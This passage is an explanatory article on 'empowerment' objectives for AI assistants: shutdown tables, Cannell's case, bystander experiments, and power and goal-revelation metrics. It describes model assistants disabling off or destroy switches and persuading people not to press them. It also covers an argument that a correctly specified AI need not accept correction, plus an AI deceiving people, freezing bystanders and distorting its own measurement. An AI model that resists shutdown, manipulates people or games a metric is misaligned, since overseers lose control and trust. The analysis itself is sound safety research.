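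| Chance of a press at each step | Switch works, off for good | Switch works, restart possible | Switch disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.2 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 22.1 | 23.1 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 12.4 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

The assistant leaves the off switch alone only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about 4% of steps when shutdown is permanent, or 47% when the person can restart it. It is least willing to accept shutdown when it thinks its help is valuable and that the person is likely to switch it off, which is when it and the person disagree most.

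As the top row shows, the person's total is highest when they have a working switch and never use it. This also gives the assistant a reason to talk them out of pressing the switch, even if the assistant would never tamper with it.

Under effective empowerment, however, a switch that the person never presses contributes nothing to what their actions actually change, so an ESR assistant would have no reason to keep it working. This applies to emergency switches, which people hope never to use.

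In all these cases, the assistant accepts shutdown because of a calculation about the person's control, and that calculation may be wrong. If the assistant has mistaken a harmful action for an empowering one, it may also calculate that the person would be worse off if it were shut down.

### Cannell's case for human empowerment

Jacob Cannell argues that human empowerment comes close to being all that a safe AI needs as an objective. The argument runs roughly as follows:

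1. Nearly every long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Plans for very different goals therefore look alike at first, and empowerment measures what they have in common.
2. People's specific values change, especially over very long periods, so an AI that fixed today's values in place could do lasting damage. People will want options whatever they come to value.
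3. A capable AI will need a way to estimate its own empowerment, and it will need models of itself and of other people.
4. A designer could therefore build an altruistic AI from the same parts as a selfish one, by applying the estimate to people instead of to the AI.

Cannell concludes that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values. Cannell also argues that most technical objections to an AI that empowers people apply equally to one that empowers itself, so anyone who thinks the first could not work should also doubt that the second could.

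Cannell accepts several awkward consequences. Sex and reproduction are the clearest human values that empowerment does not explain, and an AI that empowers only a few chosen people might try to stop them from having children. Altruistic and selfish AIs would both gather resources at first, so people could not easily tell them apart by watching them. Cannell also thinks an AI with the right objective would not need to accept correction, which means the objective would have to be right the first time.

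One reader replied with a thought experiment in which an AI forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action would lead to a different future, so the person's empowerment would be enormous, but they couldn't choose a future they wanted.

The same reader pointed out that people often want *less* power. They might fear being corrupted by power, want others to have a say, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typing error. Someone who has built exactly what they wanted may not want the ability to change it. An assistant that maximised these people's empowerment would still preserve or increase their power.

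Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having children for that reason. People give up options for things they value, and an objective that rewards having options counts this as a loss. The first step of Cannell's argument shows at most that control is useful on the way to most goals. It doesn't follow that an assistant should keep increasing a person's control once they are ready to use it.

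The comparison with selfish AI is also weaker than it looks. An AI that takes control of the encrypted box has the computing power to work out what each input does, but the person may not. An AI that empowers a person must also identify that person in the world and work out what they can do, while a selfish AI can skip both steps. A mistake in either step could leave a highly capable AI pursuing the wrong goal.

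Cannell discusses a related problem with channel capacity. Anyone with a keyboard could, in principle, type the secret codes to billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts this as something they can do, although they have no practical way of finding the codes. Cannell suggests counting only actions that a realistic model of the agent could work out. For human empowerment, this means modelling how people think, which is part of the problem the approach was meant to avoid.

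### What happens to bystanders

An assistant may also help one person at another's expense. In Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. They define *bystander disempowerment* as

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

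J is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment while a given assistant is at work. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is positive, the bystander has less control with the trained assistant than with the random one.

They prove that D is positive if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the reference does, by enough that the losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definition of D, but it shows that the harm depends on the assistant's behaviour as well as on the layout of the world.

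Yang and colleagues tested this on randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. Some assistants maximised the user's three-step effective empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost control. Each row covers 100 grids.

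| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that inferred goals disempowered bystanders more often in every row, though the difference was significant only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on a single goal treats the bystander as an obstacle and freezes them. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing them brought less benefit. The percentages count every loss, however small, and measuring against a different reference could change them.

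In the grids where the harm was worst, one assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed them, because doing so would not have helped the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The original assistant had reduced the bystander's control in 106 of 110 grids. The joint reward increased the bystander's control in 52% of those grids and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. A simple sum also lets a large gain for one person offset another's loss of all control.

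### Counting goals people can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) replaces channel capacity with a measure of which goals a person could reach. A goal is a set of world states that somebody might want. The robot estimates how likely the person would be to reach each possible goal if they tried, given their habits, mistakes and expectations about other people, without guessing which goal they actually have.

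*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their 2026 revision, derives the formulas from a list of axioms. The *capability* C(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g, discounted for delay. A person's individual power is

I = log₂ of the sum over all possible goals of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which favours reliable control. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and their power is 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, there are four goals, each with a capability of ½. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so their power is 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because an observer can always tell from the outcome which option the person chose.

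The measure also accounts for people's limits. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, but in Heitzig and Potham's model, people choose wrongly more often as the menu grows, so their power eventually falls. For a person with a rationality parameter of 3, power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options. With 100 options, it drops to 1.5 bits, whereas a perfect chooser would have 6.6. Even with 19 options, this person picks the right one only 53% of the time, so the menu that maximises their power may still be uncomfortably long.

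For similar reasons, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and the discount for delay is small, asking once raises the discounted chance of doing what they wanted from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the grid was tiny and the person was simulated.

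### Sharing power fairly

To prevent a robot from helping one person by disempowering another, the 2026 paper combines everybody's power into one number:

P = −log₂ of the sum over all people of 2^(−ξI)

A person with little power adds a lot to the sum, which lowers P, while a very powerful person adds almost nothing. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the least powerful people.

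Suppose ξ = 1, and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If a robot takes away the first person's 1 bit and gives the second person 10 bits, total power rises from 2 bits to 10, but P falls slightly below 0. P would stay below 0 however much power the second person gained.

The protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people, the robot can raise P by taking away one person's last bit and giving the other two 10 bits each. To protect one person's last bit against gains to a million others who start with 1 bit, ξ has to be almost 20. A designer who chose ξ in a two-person test could therefore get a very different result in a city.

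The full objective also adds up power over time and penalises uneven and uncertain futures. The robot is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham include this randomness because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power.

The result for shutdown resembles that of the calculation with four tasks. In a model where the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button, it usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if it expects people to use the buttons too often or if they would lose too much power without its help. The robot disables the destroy button in most cases.

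Heitzig and Potham list other worrying possibilities. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It might prefer an inaccurate model of the world in which people appear to have more power than they do.

### How attainable goals relate to channel capacity

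A November 2026 paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connects the two kinds of measure through *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that happens while they pursue it, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. The main theorem states that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actions ≤ empowerment

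Empowerment here is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the whole sequence of states, and the person can react to what they see. The information from the person's actions is what their actual behaviour sends through this channel. B is a floor calculated from individual power. For N goals that cannot be reached together,

B = log₂ N − [h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)], where e = 1 − 2^I / N

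and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If B would be negative, it counts as 0.

The three doors that work 80% of the time show why the theorem uses B instead of I. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, the person's power is log₂(3 × 0.8) = 1.26 bits, which is more than the doors' empowerment of 0.66 bits. But e is 0.2, so B equals the empowerment, 0.66 bits.

High power guarantees some revelation and some empowerment, but the reverse does not hold. In the paper's main example, a robot chooses between two settings of an interface for a person who has four possible goals and three steps. In the first setting, the person can flip one of seven switches at each step or flip none, but the switches are unrelated to the goals, and the person can't reach any of them. In the second setting, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any goal.

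| | Switch board | Real assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable histories | 8³ = 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 9.00 | 3.70 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| Goals the person can reach | None | All four |

In 12 of the 13 histories, the person reaches one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, and in the other they reach none. A robot that maximises the person's potential empowerment chooses the switch board. Adding switches widens the gap without limit.

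An ESR assistant would avoid this mistake if the person ignored the switches, because it counts only what their actual behaviour changes, but it could still fail in another way. Suppose a person has two goals and reaches the chosen one 90% of the time. If somebody rewires the interface so that each command leads to the other goal, the person never gets what they want, yet an observer who knows the wiring learns just as much from the outcome about which goal they chose, 0.9 bits. This gives the encrypted box example a mathematical basis, because no measure that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal can detect the rewiring.

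The paper also compares the measures in 50,000 random one-step situations, divided into groups of 50. Every outcome was a possible goal, which makes the measures more likely to agree. Even so, the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 58% of the groups.

A second lower bound on goal revelation requires only two figures from records of people using a system: how often they reach the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals each run satisfies on average. Suppose there are eight possible goals and each run satisfies one of them. If people reach the intended goal 90% of the time, goal revelation is at least 2.25 bits. If their success rate falls to 50%, the bound drops to 0.60 bits. A company could use such a drop as a warning that people are losing control over a system, provided it knew what they were trying to do. The paper advises against training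 a system to raise this number, because the system could learn to distort the measurement.
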